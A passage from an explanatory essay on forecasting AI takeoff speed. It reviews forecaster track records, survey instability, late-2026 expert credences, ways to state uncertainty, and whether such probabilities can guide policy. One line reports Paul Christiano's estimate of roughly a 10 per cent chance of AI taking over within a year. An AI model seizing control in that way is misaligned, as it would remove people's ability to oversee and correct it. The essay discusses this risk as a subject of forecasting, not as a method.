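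That would move someone who trusted the two forecasters equally to about 67 per cent trust in Christiano's opponent, provided the result is relevant to the question being asked. The result shows that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about their main dispute, because rapid progress at olympiad problems could come before either a gradual takeoff or a sudden one. Christiano had separately given a 4 per cent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and the winning system solved the other five problems but not that one. This earns him very little credit, because the outcome favours his forecast over even a 10 per cent forecast by only about 1.07 to 1.

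### Tournaments

Larger tournaments give a better idea of how forecasters do in general. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people to predict risks to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

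According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it by more. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
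| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the four results were independent, the combined odds would be more than 60 to 1, but they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so the true figure is much lower. The experts were also wrong in the same direction, and gave none of the four more than an even chance.

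Other prominent predictions expected progress too early. By September 2026 the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five public forecasts, and only the olympiad prediction had come true. The failures included predictions that, by dates that had passed, AI would write 90 per cent of code, join the workforce as agents, or become smarter than any human. The site selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20 per cent success rate is weak evidence of how accurate careful forecasters are.

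In much of this evidence, forecasters tended to expect AI to pass tests later than it did, while company leaders tended to expect it to change workplaces sooner than it did. But a survey about 2025 that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite found errors in the opposite directions. Respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, when the actual score was 81, and they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. A forecaster therefore can't correct for past errors by simply moving every date earlier or later.

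### What surveys ask about takeoff

Few of these questions concern takeoff itself. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median AI researcher thought there was about an even chance that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The median estimate was a 60 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of matching them. Both answers are compatible with a takeoff of one year or of twenty, and both predate the release of ChatGPT.

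Large surveys also show that such answers are unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Nothing that happened in one year could literally have brought full automation 48 years closer, so the respondents probably had only vague beliefs about such distant dates, which new chatbots could easily shift.

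More recent studies cover the mechanism of takeoff. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about the effects of accelerating AI research. With groups that small, one or two people changing their minds can move a median. The institute also runs a larger panel of experts and superforecasters, whom it will question repeatedly over three years. In one round, described in its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, it asked panellists about AI research, company valuations, hiring and data centre construction to find out whether they expected AI-driven research to cause an explosion in capabilities.

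Indirect questions like these get answers within a few years, but they test the mechanism only loosely. A company could grow quickly because AI had sped up its research, or because customers liked an ordinary product.

The panel's eighth round, in June 2026, covered the arrival of human-level AI, what might block it, and METR's time horizon. It was also the first round to repeat an earlier question, about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Asking the same panel a question again is the best way to see whether opinions have changed, because the wording and most of the people stay the same. But the panel answered before METR's report came out, so the answers can't show how the forecasters reacted to it.

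The wording of a question can also mislead people who read the results. titotal found that one question asked panellists to predict how other panellists would later judge AI progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute had presented the answers as probabilities. The institute corrected its report, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The share of panellists someone expects to report rapid progress can be very different from the probability she gives it. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 30 per cent chance, and expects 90 per cent of the panel to report it if it happens and 5 per cent to report it if it doesn't. Her best single guess at the share who will report it is 5 per cent, well below the 30 per cent chance she gives it.

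### The spread of views in late 2026

In November 2026 several well-informed people gave probabilities within a few weeks of one another, all after METR's report.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | About a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | More than 50% for an intelligence explosion within about three years |
| Ege Erdil | 10 to 20% for the same event |
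| Zvi Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence by 2030, possibly in 2027 |

These figures differ less than they appear to, because they cover different events and periods. Christiano's one-in-three figure, from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), covers one year and assumes that nobody slows down. If the chance were the same in the following year, the two-year total would be 56 per cent, which is compatible with Kokotajlo's view. Christiano also puts the risk of AI taking over within the year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. If superintelligence did arrive by late 2027 and world output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's 2018 test.

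Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about whether AI could make ten years of progress in about six months on a fixed stock of computing power. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says the evidence is too weak to assign this a high probability, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that faster progress would quickly remove other weaknesses, such as the large amount of data AI needs in order to learn. Both consider the situation serious enough to need a plan.

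Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. He changed his mind within months, mainly because of AI's progress in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and the evidence that it was already speeding up AI research.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people have gone too far and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also asks why they needed METR's confirmation before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. The criticism is fair for anyone who had ignored the companies' statements. But the companies have an interest in seeming to progress quickly, so an outside investigation that supports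 their claims is still new evidence.

Sceptics differ from one another as much as the forecasters in the table do. Naam expects rapid progress but no sudden jump. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies every concern. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) recalls that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule. He also quotes Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, who expects those now predicting an explosion within a few years to turn out "directionally correct".

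In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams notes that claims about imminent self-improvement, superintelligence and social transformation each combine a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. A good record on direction is weak support for claims about speed. Someone who predicted in 2020 that AI would become important in research has been right so far, but that prediction is consistent with expecting a takeoff to last either ten months or ten years.

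### What disagreement implies

A reader with no reason to trust Erdil more than Kokotajlo, or the reverse, could start from an average of their credences. If Erdil's credence in an explosion is 15 per cent and Kokotajlo's is 55, the simple average is 35 per cent, and the geometric mean of their odds gives about 32. To move from 15 to 55 per cent, Erdil would need evidence about seven times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. If that ratio were 1.5 for METR's findings, it would take about five independent findings of the same strength to close the gap.

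Views more extreme than these need a lot more support. A reader who gives 95 per cent to an explosion in the same period has odds about 16 times as high as Kokotajlo's, and one who gives 1 per cent has odds about one-seventeenth of Erdil's. Either reader would need strong evidence that both forecasters lack, or a good explanation of why the forecasters have misread the evidence they share. A convincing argument that both have already considered is not enough.

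Counting opinions doesn't settle the matter either, since everyone in the table was responding to the same report. The sample is also far from random, because people who expect a takeoff soon have more reason to write about it and give dates, while many who doubt it never publish a number.

Some disagreement comes from differing definitions, but Sarma and colleagues found that much of it remains among people who use the same definitions and data, even when they have similar training and work in the same organisation. This suggests that the shared evidence is too weak to overcome their different starting assumptions, such as how often trends break or how hard research is to automate. More discussion may clarify those assumptions without bringing their forecasts closer.

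The range of opinions is also not a probability interval, because informed people can all be wrong in the same direction. This has happened at least twice since 2022. Superforecasters and experts both gave low chances to the AI results of 2025, and three forecasters with very different dates all missed the acceleration of 2026. A reasonable credence could therefore be below 15 per cent or above 55 per cent.

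## How should a forecaster express uncertainty about fast takeoff?

When informed people disagree this much about how fast a takeoff would be, their uncertainty does not justify planning as if it would be slow. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes the mistake of concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the essay in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology and had called the risk of AI destroying humanity "a distant possibility, just like every other future".

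Their dispute was about extinction, but people reason the same way about takeoff speed. Someone who has no idea how long a takeoff would last has no grounds for saying it would last more than a year. Cowen also warned that long arguments about the future can create an illusion of predictability. That is a good reason to distrust any confident forecast of takeoff speed, whether fast or slow.

Alexander thought Cowen might also mean that disaster must be improbable because it is only one of many possible futures. But that makes the probability depend on how someone divides up the futures, which isn't evidence about AI. Suppose one person lists takeoff times of "under a year", "one to two years" and so on up to "nine to ten years", then "over ten years", and gives each item equal probability. A fast takeoff, meaning one that takes under a year, is one of eleven items, so it gets 9 per cent.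 If another person lists each month of the first year separately and puts everything longer into a single item, a fast takeoff gets twelve of the thirteen items, or 92 per cent.

### One chance in a million

Alexander criticised extreme confidence in *On Overconfidence*, a 2015 post on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. People using an online calculator had been asked how likely dangerous superintelligence was within a century, and some complained that the lowest available answer, 0.01 per cent, was too high. One of them put the chance of even human-level AI at one in a million or less.

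People who claim this much certainty are usually much less reliable than they think. In trivia experiments that Alexander describes, people who said they were 99 per cent sure were wrong about 20 per cent of the time. Those who gave themselves one chance in a million of being wrong were wrong about 5 per cent of the time, or 50,000 times too often. He also tests such confidence by imagining a million predictions about future technology, all held with equal confidence. At 25 a page, they would fill 27 books as long as *War and Peace*, and at most one prediction could be wrong.

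A forecaster who starts from even odds can reach a one-in-a-million credence in a fast takeoff only with evidence that is a million times as likely if no fast takeoff is coming as if one is. That would take twenty independent findings that are each twice as likely in a world without a fast takeoff, or about 34 if each is only 1.5 times as likely. Reaching a credence of 99 per cent would still take about seven independent findings that are each twice as likely if a fast takeoff is coming. Forecasters have nothing close to this much evidence in either direction. Someone can start from a much lower credence, as Thorstad does with claims he considers extraordinary, but then they need to justify that starting point.

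Tiny probabilities are sometimes justified. A forecaster can give a particular lottery ticket less than one chance in a million of winning if the number of tickets is known and each is equally likely to win. Alexander makes a similar case for Pythagoras's theorem. If 5,000 great theorems have each survived about 200 years of scrutiny, that makes a million theorem-years without a refutation, but there is no comparable record for AI takeoffs.

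Even a good model doesn't justify such an extreme probability unless the forecaster is just as sure that the model is right. Alexander describes a group of investment bankers who calculated that their trading strategy had one chance in 10^135 of missing its targets in a given year. It missed them the next year, in the financial crisis of 2007. He also notes that giving an outcome a tiny probability implies that every route to it is at least as unlikely, including routes the forecaster has never considered. If there is a 1 per cent chance that people learn to engineer far more intelligent children, and a 1 per cent chance that those children then invent human-level AI, this route alone has one chance in 10,000.

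Some of Alexander's evidence is weaker. A 5 per cent error rate on trivia isn't an estimate of the error rate for claims about AI. His examples of failed dismissals, such as the physicist Ernest Rutherford calling nuclear power "moonshine", are famous because they were wrong, so they don't show how often dismissals fail. A survey of readers of the website Less Wrong is better evidence, because some respondents were too certain in opposite directions. Of 1,400 respondents, about 80 were at least 99.9 per cent sure that intelligent aliens live elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were equally sure that they don't.

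### Why ignorance does not mean 50 per cent

Even if weak evidence rules out extreme credences, a forecaster cannot treat 50 per cent as the neutral choice for every statement. Alexander says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 per cent. That is harmless for a single meaningless sentence, but a takeoff could last under a year, between one and ten years, or more than ten. A forecaster who knew nothing about these three possibilities and followed Alexander's rule would give each of them 50 per cent, for a total of 150 per cent.

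Spreading the probability evenly over all possible lengths doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a forecaster is sure that a takeoff will last between three months and ten years, and knows nothing else.

| What she spreads evenly | Chance of a takeoff within a year |
|---|---|
| Length in years | 8% |
| Speed, in takeoffs per year | 77% |
| Length or speed on a logarithmic scale | 38% |

A takeoff's speed is 1 divided by its length, but treating all lengths as equally likely gives a very different answer from treating all speeds as equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions a case from climate science, where the time ice spends in a cloud is inversely related to how fast it falls. Spreading probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the length by the same factor, gives the same answer for length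 and speed. But the choice of the longest possible takeoff is still arbitrary, and raising it from ten years to 40 lowers the 38 per cent to 27.

In practice, nobody is completely ignorant about AI. The Astral Codex Ten essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* says that people object to a 50 per cent chance of AI destroying the world because they already know a good deal, for instance that most technologies haven't destroyed it. Takeoff forecasters likewise know that AI is already speeding up research, that estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of 1, and that experiments need computing power. A forecaster who weighs all this may still end up near 50 per cent on some question, but she should be able to explain why.

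### Stating a forecast so that others can use it

A forecaster can make "Will there be a fast takeoff?" specific enough to test by asking whether the leading company's models will make at least three years' worth of progress in the twelve months after AI takes over all of the company's research. She has to name the measure of progress, the baseline years and the person who will judge when AI has taken over. If an index of capabilities rose by 15 points a year in the baseline period, for example, the threshold is a rise of 45 points. She should also say how the question will be resolved if models reach the top of the index before gaining 45 points.

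Some definitions that forecasters use would be hard to apply. The AI Futures Project counts an AI as superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. This conveys the idea well, but there is no scale for measuring all those leads, so two honest judges could disagree about whether such an AI had arrived. If nobody can settle a forecast, it can't be used to check the forecaster's calibration.

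Forecasts of takeoff speed should be conditional on AI research being automated. Otherwise they mix the question of whether automation will happen with the question of how fast takeoff would be if it did. Suppose one forecaster gives automation by 2030 an 80 per cent chance, and a fast takeoff a 25 per cent chance if automation happens. Another forecaster reverses the two numbers. Both give a 20 per cent chance of automation by 2030 followed by a fast takeoff. But if AI research is automated in 2029, the first should expect a slower takeoff and the second a fast one.

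The forecaster should also state in the condition whether anyone slows development on purpose. In August 2026 Lifland and his co-authors admitted they had been unclear about this. Their documentation implied that their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the group had been assuming there would be none.

A single probability for a takeoff within a year also doesn't show what the forecaster expects if takeoff takes longer. Spreading the probability over lengths that increase by a constant factor is more informative, because the difference between four months and a year matters far more than the difference between nine years and ten. The credences in this example are invented and are conditional on AI having automated the research.

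| Length of takeoff | Credence |
|---|---|
| Under 4 months | 0.10 |
| 4 to 12 months | 0.20 |
| 1 to 3 years | 0.25 |
| 3 to 10 years | 0.15 |
| Over 10 years, with some acceleration | 0.05 |
| No acceleration | 0.25 |

"No acceleration" means that progress after automation stays at about its old pace. It needs its own row because a smooth curve of takeoff lengths would leave it out or spread it across the slow end. The row can also change the median a lot. If a takeoff without acceleration takes more than three years, the median length in this example is about 2.4 years, and leaving out the row would reduce it to 1.4 years.

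Forecasters who use a model should report its output and their own overall view separately. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project did this for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence. This interval starts earlier than a takeoff as defined here, because coding is only part of AI research.

| Time to superintelligence | Model's output | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
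| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He raised the second figure mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which might be large within three years. He also thought that companies with abundant AI labour would shift to research that needs less computing power. He thought the model's unknown mistakes were probably a reason to expect a slower takeoff, but he judged the other reasons stronger. Because he gave both sets of figures, a reader who accepts the model but doubts that factories could expand so quickly can tell which number to change.

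Unknown mistakes are a reason to widen a forecast, but they don't reliably push it in one direction, so moving the date to account for them can also be wrong. The first model from Lifland's team gave 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he moved his own date to 2030 to allow for mistakes nobody had found. In December 2025 he thought 2030 looked better. By November 2026, when he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the original 2028 date looked better.

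His colleague Brendan Halstead adjusted the length of takeoff in ways that others can reproduce exactly. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, he gave each simulated takeoff an equal chance of having a maximum length of two years, five years, ten years, or no maximum. To allow for research steps that the model might omit, he gave each one a 25 per cent chance of having a minimum length of six months. These numbers are guesses, but a critic can replace them and run the simulation again.

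Finally, a forecaster should report what evidence would change the estimate. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners name such triggers in advance, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research. They say either event would require planners to revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines. But both could happen with or without an intelligence explosion, so a trigger for takeoff speed has to be something that the rival models predict differently.

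### A forecast across rival models

To make such a forecast, a forecaster can weight several models by how much she trusts them, work out the probability each implies, and take the weighted average. Suppose the question is whether the first year after AI automates AI research will bring at least as much progress as three years at the old pace. The numbers here, including the weights, are illustrative.

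| What happens after automation | Weight | Chance of three years' progress | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speed-up that fades | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 |
| Acceleration | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.280 |
| A compute bottleneck | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.425 |

In the first row, the returns to research are below 1, but a large initial jump could still produce three years of progress. In the second, the returns are above 1, though progress might start too slowly to reach the threshold in time. In the third, extra researchers mostly wait for experiments. The overall credence is about 0.43.

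The forecaster can then check how much her credence depends on her weights. If she moves weight between the first two rows until acceleration has a weight of 0.20, her credence falls to 0.35. If she gives acceleration 0.50 instead, it rises to 0.50. Raising the chance of fast takeoff under a bottleneck from 0.05 to 0.10 would add only 0.01, so she should spend her time working out whether the speed-up would fade.

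Whatever weights she chooses, the result will stay between 0.05 and 0.80. But all three models might be wrong. If she moves a tenth of each model's weight to possibilities she hasn't thought of, she has to guess the chance of three years' progress in those cases. A guess of 0.4 leaves the total at about 0.42. Since the true chance in those cases could be anything from 0 to 1, the total could range from 0.38 to 0.48. Allowing for unknown possibilities therefore adds uncertainty but doesn't make a middling credence extreme.

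She can also work out in advance how she would respond to new evidence. Suppose an auditor is about to check whether a company doubled its pace of progress without giving experiments more computing power than the old trend would have. She thinks the chance that the auditor finds it did is 0.5 if the speed-up will fade, 0.6 if progress will accelerate, and 0.1 if computing power is a severe bottleneck. Starting from her original weights, this finding would raise her credence from 0.43 to 0.52, mostly because the bottleneck case would lose most of its weight. The opposite finding would lower it to 0.35.

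These two figures average 0.43, the credence she started with, when weighted by how likely she thinks each finding is. A consistent forecaster's current credence always equals the weighted average of the credences she might hold after seeing new evidence. A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to raise her credence in a fast takeoff, on average, ought to raise it now.

### Does a simulation give false rigour to guesses?

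A formula and several decimal places can make guesses look like measurements. In an online exchange with Davidson, Adam Scholl made this criticism of Davidson and Houlden's paper on the size of a software intelligence explosion. Scholl thought the paper's economics, simulation and length suggested far more evidence than it contained.

Scholl was especially worried about readers who wouldn't study the details. Many people want to know how a takeoff would go, and some may make important decisions based on the answer. They would assume that a paper promising to show "exactly" how big an explosion would be had strong evidence about its size. Scholl saw no such evidence in the paper's guesses about the limits of software.

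Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code. The paper was long because he had tried to estimate each input from several angles, and leaving out some of those angles would have made the estimates worse. Writing the model down let readers see what his assumptions implied and replace the ones they rejected. He also thought the inputs contained some information, for example about whether the returns to research would fall below 1 before ten years' worth of progress.

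He was more sympathetic to the complaint about presentation. An earlier draft had more caveats, but reviewers called them excessive. He said he had used "exactly" to distinguish the paper from an earlier one, which asked only whether progress would accelerate, and he agreed to remove the word from the top. He also said he would add a notice that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence the results, describe the limits of software as "a massive remaining uncertainty", and warn that some of the possible gains might exceed his highest estimates.

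Scholl was right about the likely effect on readers, and the changes were improvements. But dropping the simulation would have hidden the guesses without removing them. The simulation does most harm when people quote its result without its inputs. A forecaster can reduce that risk by labelling each input as measured, adjusted or guessed, and by showing the result alongside the one from another reasonable guess.

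Rounding also helps, but a forecaster can round too much. The second Astral Codex Ten essay cites research in which the extra digit in superforecasters' predictions carried information: events they gave a 23 per cent chance happened closer to 23 per cent of the time than 20. Those forecasters had practised on many questions with known answers, which nobody has done for takeoffs. In the example above, the weights support nothing more precise than "about 40 per cent". Small probabilities need more care, because rounding 4 per cent down to 1 changes the odds by a factor of about four, while rounding 43 down to 40 hardly changes them.

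### One credence or a set of them

Even a suitably rounded probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the balance of evidence, which is how far it favours one answer, from its weight, which is how much of it there is. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses gives the next toss a 50 per cent chance of heads, and someone who knows nothing about the coin might do the same. But if the next toss is heads, Laplace's rule raises the first person's estimate to only 50.5 per cent and the second's to 67 per cent. A forecaster can therefore show how much evidence she already has by saying how far new evidence would move her credence.

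Some philosophers think that a single number is wrong in principle when the evidence is this unspecific. They propose imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's opinion by a set of credences. The set can be pictured as a committee whose members each have an exact credence that fits the evidence. Each member updates on new evidence in the usual way. In the takeoff example, the committee's credences might run from 0.35 to 0.50. A finding that is twice as likely if three years' progress is coming as if it isn't would raise that range to about 0.52 to 0.67.

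A range of 0.35 to 0.50 describes which credences the forecaster considers reasonable, whereas a probability interval of four months to twelve years for the length of a takeoff describes how long the takeoff might last.

The main objection is that a set of credences gives poor guidance about what to do. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Adam Elga (2010) imagines someone whose credence in rain tomorrow runs from 10 to 80 per cent. She is offered two bets, one right after the other, and knows about both beforehand. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

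Anyone with an exact credence has a reason to take at least one of the bets, because the first is attractive at credences below 60 per cent and the second at credences above 40. But for someone with an imprecise credence, each bet is attractive at some probabilities in her range and unattractive at others, so it seems reasonable for her to refuse the first and then the second. She would then miss the $5 that taking both bets guarantees.

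The same problem arises when the probability of three years' progress is given as a range from 0.35 to 0.50. The first bet loses $11 if the progress happens and wins $9 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking if the probability is below 0.45. The second wins $12 if the progress happens and loses $8 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking if the probability is above 0.40. Taking both bets guarantees a $1 profit, but the committee is split on each one.

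One response is to choose bets using the midpoint of the range. This avoids the problem, but Elga argues that it defeats the purpose of imprecision. Evidence too vague to support a credence of exactly 45 per cent is also too vague to show that a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45.

Other philosophers have found rules for imprecise credences that forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that such a rule has counterintuitive results in other cases. It also argues that imprecise credences could describe people's beliefs accurately even if they made it hard to choose between options. Elga's bets therefore don't refute imprecise credences, but they show that a forecaster who gives a range also needs a rule for acting on it.

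Another drawback of a very wide range is what philosophers call belief inertia. If the committee includes every credence from 0 to 1, it will still include every credence after any evidence that doesn't settle the question. Someone who says that the chance of a fast takeoff "could be anything" in this strict sense can never learn from a better estimate of the returns to research. To do so, she would have to rule out some credences at the start.

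For most purposes, a forecaster can give one credence and say how far it would move under other reasonable weights, for example "about 40 per cent, or 35 to 50 depending on how likely acceleration is". Readers can score the single figure and compare it with other forecasts. The range, with the reason given for it, shows them which disagreement matters most and that a difference of a few percentage points means little.

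## Are such uncertain probabilities useful for decisions?

A credence of about 40 per cent, with a range of 35 to 50, helps a government only if it bears on a choice the government has to make. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Only part of their argument applies to the speed of a takeoff.

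### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to similar past cases, by deriving it from a well-supported theory, or by showing a good record on earlier forecasts. Car insurers have data on many past accidents. Choosing a different set of drivers for comparison might change an estimate by 20 per cent, but the estimate is still accurate enough for their business. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to model how frequency falls as size rises, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic impact occurs.

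Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable past cases for AI. They think we can't learn from the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The critic titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction. But that trend would describe today's systems, and people are worried about later ones.

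That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at no more than a hundredth of that, although the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

Forecasters' track records can't tell us whom to trust about very rare events, because errors about such events barely change their scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousand-fold. Yet we would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of detecting the difference with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with a Brier score.

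They also argue that a government can't legitimately restrict people's freedom, for instance by telling companies to stop releasing open models, without explaining why. They don't think an expert's hunch counts as an explanation, though they don't object to using such forecasts in research or private decisions.

### How much of this applies to takeoff speed

The objection about past cases and theory is weaker for forecasts of takeoff speed. Forecasters can measure the returns to research in software, and Jones's law has helped economists explain past growth. But the objection still has force, because the measurements come from years when people did the research, and nobody has tested the law on a workforce of AI systems.

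The point about track records mostly fails here, because it depends on the probabilities being tiny. If a kind of event happens 40 per cent of the time, about ten such events will typically favour a forecaster who said 40 per cent over one who said 10 per cent by 20 to 1. There will be at most one takeoff, so the ten events would have to be milestones on the way to it. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting milestones, provided the definitions are meaningful. When they wrote, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but parity was defined as performance on graduate exams in three subjects, which they thought mattered little for policy.

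Forecasters also disagree less about takeoff. Erdil's credence in an intelligence explosion and Kokotajlo's differ by a factor of about four.

However, a fast takeoff is not in itself a disaster, so to estimate the harm a forecaster also needs the chance that it goes badly. The original objections apply almost in full to that estimate. If she gives a fast takeoff a 40 per cent chance, and thinks the chance of catastrophe in that case could be anything from 1 to 50 per cent, her probability of a catastrophic fast takeoff could be from 0.4 to 20 per cent.

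### What a decision requires

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a decision still depends on a probability when nobody states one. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million. On average it saves $20 million multiplied by the chance of the loss, so it is worth taking if that chance is above 5 per cent. A government that rejects the precaution is acting as if the chance were lower, whether or not any official has stated a probability.

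Many choices therefore need only a rough range of probabilities. The table shows the average gain from precautions that differ in price but avert the same loss of 20. The last two columns use credences like Erdil's and Kokotajlo's, with the simplifying assumption that the loss follows whenever the explosion happens.

| Cost | Pays above | Gain at 15% | Gain at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2 | 10 |
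| 4 | 20% | −1 | 7 |
| 8 | 40% | −5 | 3 |
| 12 | 60% | −9 | −1 |

Both forecasters should buy the cheapest precaution and refuse the most expensive, so their disagreement matters only for the two in between. If only half of all explosions caused the loss, the thresholds would double to 10, 40, 80 and 120 per cent. Erdil should still buy the cheapest precaution, and nobody should buy the most expensive, because its threshold would be above 100 per cent.

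The same arithmetic shows when better evidence is worth paying for. The forecaster with a credence of 0.425 in three years' progress expected an audit of computing power to move it to about 0.52 or 0.35. If that much progress would cause the loss, a precaution costing 8 gains her 0.5 on average without the audit. With the audit, she can buy the precaution only if her credence rises, which increases her average gain to about 1.1, so the audit is worth up to 0.6. The audit is worth nothing for the precaution that costs 1, because she would buy that one whatever the result.

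Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that policymakers can ask experts for things other than probabilities, even when expert judgement is the best evidence available. Asking whether the chance is above 5 per cent would often be enough. It would also help the government meet its duty to explain itself, because ministers would have to defend "more than 5 per cent" rather than "43 per cent".

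A reader pointed out a weakness in this reply in the comments on the essay. A decision depends on how much a precaution changes the chance of harm, and a forecast alone doesn't show that. If everyone expected engineers to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the forecast risk would be near zero, even though someone would still need to deflect it. Analysts can work out what would happen if people did nothing about an asteroid, but there is no clear equivalent for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of building products. A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown partly fixes this, but someone still has to estimate what a slowdown would achieve.

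Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The first requirement is sensible, but the second is too strict because it would rule out almost anything that works like insurance. The precaution costing 1 is a waste if the risk is negligible but well worth it if the risk is 15 per cent. Another reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to do well if the risk is high, and pointed out that the essay confidently says restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about what raises it.

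### Pascal's mugging

Some people have the opposite worry, that probabilities can justify too much. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for £5 and promises to use magical powers to save a quadrillion lives. Someone who thinks the promise has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true would calculate that paying saves a thousand lives in expectation. If she lowers the probability, the stranger can promise to save more lives. Most people would keep their money, though philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

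The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in heaven or hell makes it rational to believe in God. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar reasoning among people who count everyone who might ever live as a victim of extinction. They conclude that the loss would be so large that reducing the risk outweighs every other goal, however unlikely extinction is.

A precaution against a fast takeoff is worth taking if the loss it would avert is more than 1/p times its cost, where p is the probability that the precaution is needed. At one chance in a trillion, the loss has to be more than a trillion times the cost, but at 5 per cent the threshold is only 20 times the cost, and at 40 per cent two and a half times. At these higher probabilities, the case for inexpensive precautions doesn't depend on astronomical numbers, so someone who refuses to let such numbers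 into her decisions can still accept it.

Tiny probabilities can still enter at a later step, though. If someone gives a fast takeoff a 40 per cent chance, gives extinction one chance in a million in that case, and then multiplies by all future generations, the argument is still weak because it depends on the one-in-a-million estimate. An opponent can also reverse it by claiming an equally tiny chance that delaying AI would lead to the loss of as many future lives.

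Narayanan and Kapoor extend the warning about Pascal's mugging to a 1 per cent risk to billions of people, which they say would justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. But a 1 per cent risk is too large to count as a Pascal's mugging, since households insure against fires that are much less likely than that in a given year. They can fairly ask how anyone arrived at the 1 per cent.

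### Plans for more than one future

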